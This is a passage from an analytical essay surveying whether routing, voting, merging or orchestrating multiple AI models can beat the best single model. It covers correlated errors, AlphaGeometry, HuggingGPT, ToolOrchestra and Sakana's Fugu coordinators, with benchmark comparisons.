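The last row is for the ideal router, which picks a member with the right answer whenever any member has it. Its 49% on the fourth domain is misleading because no member has any skill there. If their 20% scores come from lucky guesses, a router can't tell from the question which member will guess correctly. Such guesses can make up a large part of an ideal router's score on multiple-choice tests.

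Suppose a task has two steps, each needing a different specialist's skill, and fails if either step fails. A pipeline that gives each step to the right specialist succeeds 81% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9$), compared with 18% for one specialist doing both steps. With the router that is right four times in five, the pipeline succeeds 58% of the time. Over ten steps that alternate between the two domains, the perfectly routed pipeline succeeds about 35% of the time, while a single specialist succeeds about once in 5,000 attempts.

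Choosing among whole answers therefore works only for tasks that at least one member can do alone, while combining members' work on separate steps can extend to other tasks. But the 81% holds only if the task divides cleanly and each step falls within some member's domain. If one step came from the fourth domain, the two-step pipeline would fall back to 18%.

### Diversity and ability

Members of a group can also take turns improving one solution. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem about this arrangement, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, agents search a set of solutions, each with a value. One agent improves a solution until it gets stuck, and another continues from there. An agent's ability is the average value it reaches alone from a random starting point.

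The theorem has three important conditions. No agent always finds the best solution alone, at least one agent can improve any given solution that is not the best, and exactly one agent has the highest ability. Under these conditions, if the pool is large enough, a sufficiently large random group drawn from it will outperform an equally large group of its individually best agents.

Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, with values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. One agent can move from 0.2 or 0.5 to 1 but gets stuck at 0.7. A second agent can only move from 0.7 to 1. Averaged over the four starting points, the first agent reaches 0.925 alone and the second 0.675. Ten copies of the first agent still average 0.925, but the two agents together always reach 1.

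The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial once one sees why it holds. In a large enough pool, the "best agents" are all copies of the single best one, so they get stuck in the same places. The random group succeeds because the conditions guarantee that at least one member can always make progress. The theorem compares a complete set of skills with many copies of one agent, which is a poor basis for general claims about diverse groups of people.

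It does give a precise reason why copies of one model add little to one another. But applying it to narrow AI systems means assuming most of what is in dispute. Every agent must be able to recognise an improvement when it finds one, which a protein model could not do for a legal argument, and for each obstacle the group must already contain an agent that can overcome it.

### How often real models fail together

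Developers can reduce shared errors by combining models from different companies, but probably by less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

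Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. This makes it less likely that combining the strongest available models would surpass the frontier. But random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and two models can choose the same one without having anything unusual in common.

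Later studies measured how often models are wrong on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The mean error correlation was 0.39, so by the formula for effective numbers the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for simulated independent voters with the same error patterns. On two further datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to infer which voters to trust, closed at most 11% of the gap between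 the actual vote and independent voting.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since annotators often disagreed too, but grouping the items by how much annotators disagreed explained only a small part of the gap. Results elsewhere are similar. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images are equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

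The correlation between pairs of models' errors still doesn't determine how well a combination can perform. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated. All three could be right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two wrong on the rest, in which case a majority vote scores 25% and an ideal router 100%. With the same accuracies and correlations, all three could instead be wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one wrong on the rest, in which case the vote and the router both score 75%.

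For this reason, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, recommends measuring how often all the models fail at once. If this rate is $\beta$, no method that returns one member's answer can score above $1 - \beta$, and the most it can gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus $\beta$. Chen measured this for 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. The best model scored 83.6%, and all the models failed on 5.2% of the problems, so the most such a method could gain was 11.2 points. The 5.2% is more than twice what a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations, though it rests on only 17 problems.

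Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model missed. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without answer options, all the models missed the same 12.7%. Some of the apparent coverage on the multiple-choice version was therefore probably luck, as in the fourth-domain example.

Actual routers captured very little of the possible gain. On an easier mixture of benchmarks, an ideal router over 15 models would have beaten the best model by 4.4 points. Chen's best trained router captured 9% of that gain, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A language model given a description of each model's strengths sent every question to the strongest one. Majority votes among three models scored an average of 2 points below their best member on this mixture and 10 points below on a harder test, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When Chen matched the models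 for accuracy, votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

These are all general models, and it is rarely possible to tell from a question which of them will answer it correctly. The measurements are little evidence about routing among systems that were narrow from the start, where recognising the question's domain can be easy.

### Whether a market leaves anything to gain

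Combinations of models on sale may also add little for an economic reason. Roth (2026), in *The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis*, borrows the no-arbitrage principle from finance, which holds that a competitive market should leave no easy profit from recombining what is for sale. Let $F(b)$ be the accuracy of the best single model that costs at most $b$ per question. The hypothesis is that, at any moment, no simple combination that also costs at most $b$ does much better than $F(b)$. Otherwise, someone could buy cheap models, combine them and undercut the developers of expensive ones.

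Roth then works out what the models must be like if this is true. Suppose three models vote, each gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the best single model for the same total price gets 85. If the three made independent mistakes, their vote would get about 90. For the vote to do no better than the single model, at least 15 questions must each be missed by two or more of the three. In general, Roth shows that when models can be run together within the budget, their mistakes must be concentrated on a small fraction of questions, with a large shared core that is hard for all of them.

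For routing, the hypothesis implies that no specialist has a big advantage on a common, recognisable kind of question. If a tenth of all questions concern tax law, and a specialist at the same price is 20 points better on them than the best general model, a router that sends them to the specialist gains 2 points overall. The hypothesis still allows for excellent specialists in rare subjects, because a chess engine that is 70 points better on one question in a thousand adds less than a tenth of a point.

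Verified selection, in which a reliable checker chooses among the models' answers, has an accuracy of $1 - \beta$. If it gains little over the best model, $\beta$ must be close to that model's error rate, which means that the other models also get wrong nearly every question that the best model misses. This accuracy depends on the checker being reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks their answers correct when it makes the same mistakes.

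Roth tested the hypothesis on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, using quarterly snapshots of commercially available models. The gains from combining models were small, errors were strongly concentrated, and there was little specialisation. These results fit the theory, but the choice of MMLU favours it. Strong models already answer most of the questions correctly, which limits what any combination could gain, and mistakes in the answer key make models appear to share errors when they have answered correctly. The result also doesn't show that competition made the models similar, because developers using similar data could produce similar models, which would leave little room for arbitrage too.

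Some evidence points the other way when solutions are easy to check. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* describes a reseller that splits its budget between two models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek v3.2, to fix reported software faults. Customers pay only for solutions they can verify, and simple strategies were enough to make arbitrage viable. This opportunity could disappear once developers cut prices or release better models, as arbitrage opportunities in finance tend to.

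The hypothesis covers voting, routing and selection, but not pipelines that complete tasks no member could complete alone, so a patchwork AGI would not contradict it.

Andrew Trask takes nearly the opposite view in a post titled *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*. Trask argues that from now on, a weighted ensemble of weaker models will always beat any single system, at lower cost. The main reason is that "different AI models make different mistakes", which tend to cancel out. A stronger new model wouldn't change this, because the ensemble could add it. As evidence, Trask reports that a combination of frontier models scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and cites newer results in which combinations of cheaper models matched the most capable one on the market.

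Part of this is true almost by definition. An ensemble with the right weights can't do worse than its best member, since it could put all its weight on that member. Whether it does better depends on the errors. Suppose two models have unbiased errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the first is more accurate. Adding a little of the second to the average lowers the variance only if

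$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

If the weaker model's typical error is 1.25 times as large as the stronger model's, the correlation between their errors has to be below 0.8 for a weighted average to improve on the stronger model. At a correlation of 0.7, even the best weighting reduces the squared error by only about 2%, and the user pays for two models. One of Trask's examples is a model combined with itself, where any gain comes from extra computation rather than from models making different mistakes.

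Trask's claim about capability is most plausible when cost doesn't matter, every strong model is available to the network, and someone knows good weights for the questions at hand. Chen's unweighted votes show what can happen without good weights. Only the claim that combinations will also always be cheaper conflicts with Roth's hypothesis, which is most plausible where companies compete on price, buyers send a broad mix of questions, and answers are difficult to check. Where a program can test each answer, as with software repairs, a cheap combination has a much better chance of beating the best single model at the same price.

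## Experiments that join specialised models

The studies of shared errors all used models that were already broad. Experiments with narrow models are more relevant to whether narrow parts can produce general capability, but there are fewer of them, and most also use a general language model for part of the task. The most informative results therefore come from experiments in which researchers replaced or removed one component and kept the rest.

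### Language models that call other models

In 2022 the best language models accepted only text, and many vision models could match a picture to a phrase but not write a sentence. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) joined the two kinds by having them exchange text. To caption a photograph, a vision model first picked the most likely places, objects and number of people from fixed lists. A template turned these into a prompt for the language model GPT-3, which wrote 20 candidate captions, and the vision model then picked the one that best matched the picture.

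On 100 test images, the captions scored 44.5 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match ones that people wrote. The best earlier method with no training on the task scored 18.0, and a system trained specifically for captioning scored 152.4. Together the two models could caption images, which neither could do alone, but the specialised system did it far better. Part of that gap was due to style, since adding three sample captions to the prompt raised the score to 76.3. The text passed between the models also omitted details such as the colour of a shirt or the relative positions of objects.

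On a second test, captioning pictures that accompany articles, the pair scored 38.9 and a system trained for the task scored 11.3. But Zeng and colleagues found that the language model did about as well from the article alone, so the vision model may have added very little.

People wrote the script for each exchange, so every new application needed a new script. A year later, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, gave that job to ChatGPT, which planned the work and called single-purpose models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. In one of their examples, a user supplies a picture of a person and asks for a new picture with the same pose, based on a text description, and then for a spoken description. The system handles the request in four stages:

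1. ChatGPT breaks the request into six tasks: pose detection, image generation from the pose and the text, object detection, image classification, captioning, and text-to-speech. It also notes which tasks need the output of another, so image generation has to wait for the pose.
2. For each task, a program finds models of the right type and shortlists the most downloaded ones. ChatGPT reads their descriptions and picks one.
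3. The chosen models run, in parallel where possible. Where one task needs another's output, the plan contains a placeholder, which the program replaces with the actual result.
4. ChatGPT reads all the results and writes the reply.

No component could have met this request alone, if only because it requires several kinds of input and output. The system therefore passes the no-member test, though this is a fairly easy way to pass it.

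Shen and colleagues also swapped the coordinator while keeping the same library of specialists, and had people judge the results on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as coordinator, the system met 63% of the requests. It met 16% with Vicuna-13b, a smaller open model, and 7% with Alpaca-13b. The system met few requests without a capable general model to direct the specialists, which supports the objection that its generality comes from the coordinator. The judges considered 58% of Vicuna's plans reasonable, so many of its failures must have come after planning.

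Even good coordinators often planned complicated requests incorrectly. On a set of 46 requests annotated by experts, GPT-4 correctly planned 41% of the sequential requests and 58% of the branching ones, while GPT-3.5 managed 18% and 21%.

Shen and colleagues could add a new specialist just by supplying its description. But ChatGPT had to choose every task from a fixed list of types, so the system could not meet the breadth test's requirement to plan for kinds of task that nobody had listed.

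### A language model and an exact solver

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry, is a better example of combining narrow parts because both of its parts are narrow. It pairs a deduction engine with a small language model (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). The engine applies fixed geometric and algebraic rules to the facts of a problem until it reaches the conclusion or can derive nothing more. It can't add a new point to the diagram, which many olympiad proofs require, so the language model suggests one. The language model has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, and it was trained only on 100 million proofs that the researchers generated by running the engine on random diagrams.

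The engine and the language model take turns. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. If the engine can't find a proof, the language model can add a point D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have the same side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the system repeats this loop and explores hundreds of alternative constructions in parallel.

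Trinh and colleagues tested several versions on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules suggesting points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The version with hand-written rules had as much computation as AlphaGeometry, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference between them. More computation wouldn't help the engine alone either, because it stops once it has derived everything its rules allow.

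*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result for a stronger successor. Its engine alone solved 16 of 50 olympiad problems, and the full system solved 42. The language model could not produce complete proofs alone, although most of its individual steps were valid or at least not demonstrably wrong. The system therefore convincingly passes the no-member test.

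It also shows that a combination can work without an intelligent coordinator. A fixed loop decides which part runs next, and replacing the small language model with the much broader GPT-4 made the system worse. This fits Minsky's view that mindless parts can do more together than alone.

However, two features of the design make it hard to copy. First, the engine is a perfectly reliable checker within its rules, so many bad suggestions from the language model do little harm. When Chervonyi and colleagues allowed only the most likely suggestion and no search, the system solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed added points. With 32 suggestions it solved 9, and with the full search it solved all 26. Second, the developers trained the language model for this particular engine, an advantage that separately built systems don't have. When Trinh and colleagues left out the training on the engine's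 ordinary deductions, AlphaGeometry's score fell from 25 to 21, which suggests that the language model needs to learn what the engine can do.

The pair became much stronger in geometry but did not become general. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the formal language in which the system reads problems, and the language now covers 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. It still can't express three-dimensional figures, inequalities or problems with a variable number of points. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) describes even the extended language as a specialist's tool.

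Moving to another field of mathematics would require a formal description of its objects, a generator of random starting points, a deduction engine, and a way to trace which premises each proof used. Trinh and colleagues expect each of these to take considerable engineering. Engineers could build a separate system for every field this way, but the systems would still depend on them to enter a new one.

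Adding another geometry solver helps in a more limited way. Wu's method turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), adding it to AlphaGeometry's deduction engine solved 21 of the same 30 problems, and adding it to the full AlphaGeometry solved 27. The two solvers work separately, so combining them only increases the number of geometry problems solved.

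### Merging specialists into one model

Merging removes the need to pass text between models, because it combines their weights. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained one "seed" model on mixed text, made eight copies, and trained each further on a different kind of text, such as court opinions. They then averaged the copies:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the list of weights of specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its share. They compared the results by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

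With equal shares, the largest merged model was meant to handle all eight kinds of text. Its perplexity on them was 18.0, worse than the 14.2 of an ordinary model trained with the same total computation. When Li and colleagues set the shares according to how relevant each specialist was to the text in question, perplexity fell to 13.4, slightly better than the 13.8 they got by using only the most relevant specialist. But those shares differ between kinds of text, so 13.4 is the average perplexity of several merged models, each adjusted to one kind.

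Running all the specialists and averaging their predictions worked best, with a perplexity of 13.0 on the eight familiar kinds of text and 16.3 on eight new ones, where the ordinary model had 18.4. Specialisation mattered, because a similar group trained on random portions of the data scored a worse 20.4 on the new kinds. This is some, but limited, evidence that specialists can help outside their own domains, since predicting text is a much weaker requirement than completing a task, and running all eight models takes more computation than running one.

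Li and colleagues also tested removing specialists. Among their smallest models, leaving out the specialist for a given kind of text raised perplexity on that text by an average of 9.4, from 17.2. Removing the shared seed training was far more damaging. When the copies started from the same random weights but trained only on their own domains, averaging them failed, and perplexity rose into the thousands. Merging of this kind therefore depends on starting the specialists from a shared model that already has some breadth.

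*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) puts parts of separately trained specialists side by side in a mixture-of-experts model, averages the remaining parts, and then trains the combined model further. Unlike in an ordinary mixture of experts, the specialists start as finished models, but the combined model still needs joint training to learn how to use them.

The most striking result from merging concerns mathematics in Japanese. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, combined a Japanese language model with two English models specialised in mathematics. All three descend from the same base model, Mistral-7B. A common way to merge such relatives is to add up what each learned after the base:

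$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The number $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly specialist $k$ counts. The changes can interfere with one another, for example when training raised a weight in one specialist and lowered it in another. Akiba and colleagues used methods that discard some changes and resolve such conflicts. They then used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far, to try 1,000 combinations of settings, and kept the one that did best on 1,069 Japanese mathematics problems.

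On 250 separate test problems, the Japanese model scored 9.6% and the mathematics models 18.4% and 30.0%. The merged model scored 52.0%. A second step, in which the algorithm also arranged layers from different models in sequence, raised the score to 55.2%.

These totals alone don't prove that the merged model has a new skill. If the three parents had solved entirely different problems, a router that always chose the right parent could have reached 58%. But Akiba and colleagues also compared the answers problem by problem, and the merged models solved some that none of the parents had solved. The merged models are the same size as the parents or slightly larger, so they didn't do this by using several times the computation for each answer.

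It is less clear how much of the new skill came from combination. An answer counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so a mathematics model could find the right number and still score nothing. The merge may mostly have joined existing mathematical ability to a tendency to answer in Japanese. The search also learned from 1,069 similar problems. When Akiba and colleagues trained the parent models directly on those problems, the best result was 43.2%, which accounts for a good part of the improvement. Merging still scored higher, and it raised general Japanese ability above that of the Japanese parent, whereas direct training often reduced that ability.

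One could also translate Japanese problems and give them to an English model. Akiba and colleagues argue that this would fail for questions that depend on Japanese culture, because an English mathematics model might lack the necessary background. If they are right, merging can help with tasks that need two skills in the same step, which a pipeline handles badly. Their experiment shows this for one pair of skills in closely related models, whereas models as different as a chess engine and a protein model have no comparable set of weights to average.

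### Small coordinators with large tools

More recently, researchers have trained small models to delegate. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right, how much money and time the system spent, and how well it followed the user's preferences about tools. The resulting model, Orchestrator, could use web search, local document search, a code interpreter, and other language models, including some specialised in mathematics or code.

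Orchestrator, a small model that coordinates specialist models and other tools, scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 with search and a code interpreter scored 35.1% and cost about three times as much per task. GPT-5 was also one of Orchestrator's tools, so the result does not show that a small coordinator and a set of specialists can beat a large general model on their own.

The comparisons that Su and colleagues ran show how much this matters. With only search and the code interpreter, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 4.7%. Once it could call the other models as well, it scored 30.6%, still without training. Training added another 6.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the pool of models, and the calls show which of those models counted most:

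| Coordinator with the full pool | Calls to GPT-5 per task | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 21.2% |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 5.1 | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.0 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2 | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 34.6% |
| Orchestrator | 1.6 | 37.1% |

The numbers of calls are averages over three benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. Still, among the untrained coordinators, the ones that called GPT-5 more often scored higher. As a coordinator, GPT-5 passed much of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini and did far worse than when it had no other models to call. Orchestrator had the highest score despite making the fewest calls to GPT-5. Delegating well therefore seems to be a separate skill, one that a small model can learn even if a stronger model lacks it.

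Su and colleagues also gave Orchestrator a different set of models, none of which it had used in training. The set did not include GPT-5, and its strongest general models included Claude Opus 4.1. Orchestrator's score dropped to 22.0%, not far above the 19.8% that Claude Opus 4.1 reached with only search and a code interpreter. On FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the difference was larger, 73.8% against 63.5%. The coordinator improved the score in both cases, but on the hardest questions the score depended largely on the strongest general models in the pool. The most informative experiment about narrow systems, a trained coordinator with only narrow models to call, is missing.

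Newer systems rely even less on narrow models. In Ruan, Xu and colleagues' *AORCHESTRA* (2026), a coordinator creates a new agent for each subtask by choosing its instructions, background information, tools and underlying model. The agents are specialised only in that each is a general model given a particular role. Fine-tuning the coordinator improved results on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks, by 11.5%. The choice of general model mattered at least as much. The average score over three benchmarks was 71.6% with Gemini 3 Flash, 58.4% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 55.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Sakana Fugu (2026) also coordinates frontier general models.

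### General models against specialists

Combining narrow systems is useful only while they can do tasks that a general model can't do, or can't do as cheaply. In geometry, specialised systems were still far ahead at the start of 2025. Chervonyi and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems, while two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Gemini, solved none.

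That lead did not last long. Later in 2025 a general model, Gemini Deep Think, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) mentions. The two systems worked on different sets of problems, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the olympiad also covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics, which AlphaGeometry2 was not built to handle.

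In AlphaGeometry2, specialising the language model from the start brought no measurable benefit. Chervonyi and colleagues trained one version from scratch on geometry and fine-tuned another that had already been trained on other mathematics, and the two solved equally many problems. Replacing the special geometry notation with ordinary English made no difference either. The versions suggested somewhat different points to add to the diagrams, so using them together helped.

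General models can now also do some of the work for which HuggingGPT needed specialised models. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT had to call other models to process images, whereas Gemini 1.5, the basis for AlphaGeometry2's language model, accepts images directly.

How well a merged model compares with general models depends on their size and date. The merged Japanese mathematics model, with 7 billion parameters, easily beat three general models with 70 billion, none of which scored above 18%. It still fell well short of GPT-4, the best general model available, which scored 78.8% on the same test.

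More recently, Orchestrator was trained with rewards for both accuracy and low cost, so its choices allow a comparison of specialised and general models. It averaged about eight calls per task, of which 4.6 went to general models and only 0.3 to models specialised in mathematics or code. The mathematics specialists were older than GPT-5, however, and might have fared better against models of their own generation. The other 3.3 calls went to search and the code interpreter. These tools are also narrow, but they supply current information and exact computation, which a general model can't reliably produce from memory.

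## Experiments that combine general-purpose models from different companies

Experiments that combine general models from different companies test the claim that these models differ enough for a group of them to beat the best one, which is a smaller claim than the patchwork hypothesis. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions since 2024, largely because they compared the groups with different single models.

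### Mixing models or repeating the best one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of models arranged in layers. Every model in the first layer answers the request. Every model in the next layer receives the request and all of those answers, with an instruction to write one better answer and a warning that some of the answers it received may be wrong. In the last layer, a single model, the aggregator, writes the final version.

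With six open models and three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for the best of the six models alone. The test has 805 everyday instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 estimates how likely each answer is to be preferred to one from an older GPT-4 model, so the score, which is corrected for length, measures preference more than correctness. The system did much worse when the same model that served as aggregator only ranked the answers and returned the top one, so the aggregator was doing more than selecting the best answer.

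Wang and colleagues tested whether variety mattered by giving the same aggregator either answers from six different models or six answers from one model. The mixture scored 61.3% and the repeated model 56.7%, but the comparison depends on which model is repeated. The 56.7% matches the score they report for Qwen1.5-110B as the only source of answers. When WizardLM was the only source, the score was 63.8%, higher than the mixture's.

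Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison central to their reply, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They took six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, and combined them with the same aggregator as before. This scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for a mixture of all six models. Alone, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1%, so many of the answers in the mixture were much worse than WizardLM's.

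The winning system still used two models, since Qwen1.5-110B wrote the final answer from WizardLM's drafts. Li and colleagues also tested two smaller models that each handled both drafting and writing the final answer. One model's score rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%, so repetition alone produced a real gain, but a much smaller one than the winning system's.

Adding a different model usually makes the answers more varied, but it lowers their average quality if that model is weaker. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on more than 70 sets of answers by fitting

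$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma,$$

where $t$ is the accuracy of the combined system, $q$ is the average accuracy of the models that supply the answers, and $d$ is roughly the number of distinct answers among the six. They rescaled $q$ and $d$ so that one unit is one standard deviation. On CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, $\alpha$ was 4.5 and $\beta$ was 1.4, so a typical increase in quality was worth about three times as much as a typical increase in diversity. Quality also mattered more on MMLU and on a set of competition mathematics problems, though by less. Diversity helped on all three tests when quality stayed the same.

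They also mixed a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model, all fairly small. The best of 13 mixtures averaged 60.0% over the three tests. The coding model, which had the highest average alone, scored 59.7% when it answered six times. Giving each test to the model that was best at it, again with six answers, raised the average to 62.7%, but this requires knowing which test a question comes from. Choosing the model by type of question therefore added about 3 points to the coding model's average, while mixing added about a third of a point.

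Mixing models makes more sense when nobody knows which one is best. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B had almost the same score on MMLU, 66.4% and 66.2%, but combining six answers from Llama gave 71.3%, while combining six from Qwen gave 69.0%. Combining three answers from each gave 70.7%, close to the better choice. In another test, Li and colleagues started with 30 combined answers from Qwen. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding the weaker coding model instead lowered it by more than 1.5%.

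### Coordinators that choose among models

A system can avoid the trade-off by calling each model only where it is strong. Researchers at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built two coordinators that learn to do this. Both choose from the same seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the coordinator. The coordinator reads the conversation so far, and a small added layer, called a head, uses its internal state to choose which model to call next and whether that model should plan, do the work or check it. The system ignores any text the coordinator would write. The process ends when a checker accepts the answer, or after five turns.

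Training this coordinator is hard because the only feedback from each run is whether it succeeded, and each parameter has very little effect on the outcome. Xu and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary method, as Akiba and colleagues did for merging. It scored 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 25.3% for a standard reinforcement-learning method.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues gave single models five times the usual output limit, or let them revise their answers over five turns. They report that Trinity beat all of these. They also tested having one model fill all three roles. GPT-5 did best in this arrangement, averaging 66.0% over four benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for Trinity. But on RLPR, a test of general reasoning, Gemini filling all three roles scored 43.0%, while Trinity scored 40.7%.

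The second coordinator, the Conductor, has 7 billion parameters and writes plans in ordinary language, with about three steps on average. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averaged 77.3% over seven benchmarks, against 74.8% for GPT-5. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to call the same models in the same proportions but did worse. Nielsen and colleagues trace the difference to the instructions it wrote, so performance depends on more than choosing the right models. A further-trained version beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% in tests with limited output, even with only the open models in its pool.

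Those output limits have a large effect on such comparisons. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the Conductor scored 66.7% and GPT-5 46.7% when every model had to keep its answers short. With no limit, they scored 93.3% and 90.8%. The Conductor's lead shrank from 20 points to 2.5, probably because a chain of short answers gives a system more room to reason than a single short answer does. Trinity also had only a small lead without limits, scoring 86.2% on LiveCodeBench against 83.8% for GPT-5. When Xu and colleagues allowed it only two turns, it scored 82.3%, less than GPT-5 alone.

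### How Sakana Fugu works

In June 2026 Sakana AI turned these designs into two products, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. According to the launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, a customer sends a request as if to a single model and never sees the underlying models. Those models, called workers, include Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

Fugu, the faster of the two, is based on Trinity but does not assign roles. Its head scores each worker, and the system sends the request to one of them. In a long task, Fugu chooses again at every step, so several workers may take part.

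Training had two stages. In the first, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on a large collection of questions with known answers and recorded how often each succeeded. If worker $j$ succeeds on question $i$ with average reward $\bar r_{i,j}$, the training target for choosing it is

$$p_i(j) = \frac{\exp(\bar r_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\bar r_{i,k}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. Suppose three workers succeed 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The targets are then about 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. A simpler scheme would label the first worker correct and the other two wrong, which would hide the fact that the second is nearly as good.

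Success on single questions poorly predicts how a worker behaves in a long job. Some models plan well but are unreliable when editing files or responding to an error message. In the second stage, Sakana AI therefore trained the coordinator on whole tasks based on real sessions with coding assistants. It used the same evolutionary method as in Trinity, with a reward of 1 if the task was finished and 0 otherwise.

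Fugu-Ultra is slower and builds on the Conductor. For each request, it writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step consists of a subtask in ordinary language, the worker assigned to it, and an access list that specifies which earlier results that worker may see. In a two-step programming example from Nielsen and colleagues, one worker devises an algorithm, and a second worker sees that algorithm and writes it in Python. The same format can describe independent attempts that a final worker compares, or a draft followed by a review.

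Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning. A workflow earns 0 if the program can't read it, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. The coordinator writes several workflows for the same question, and training compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four workflows receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the values of $A$ are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first workflow more likely and the last less likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to label good and bad ways of dividing the work.

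The access lists also limit how much workers influence each other. When all the workers could see everything, the others tended to follow the first one to act and added little, which Sakana AI calls orchestration collapse. Within a workflow, each worker therefore sees only its own actions and whatever its access list allows. This should also make one worker's mistake less likely to spread to the others. Workers can still see what others did in earlier workflows of the same conversation, so that they do not each have to rediscover the same files.

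### Fugu against its own workers

Sakana AI compared both products with three of their workers on 11 benchmarks. The last column below gives the highest score among those three.

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
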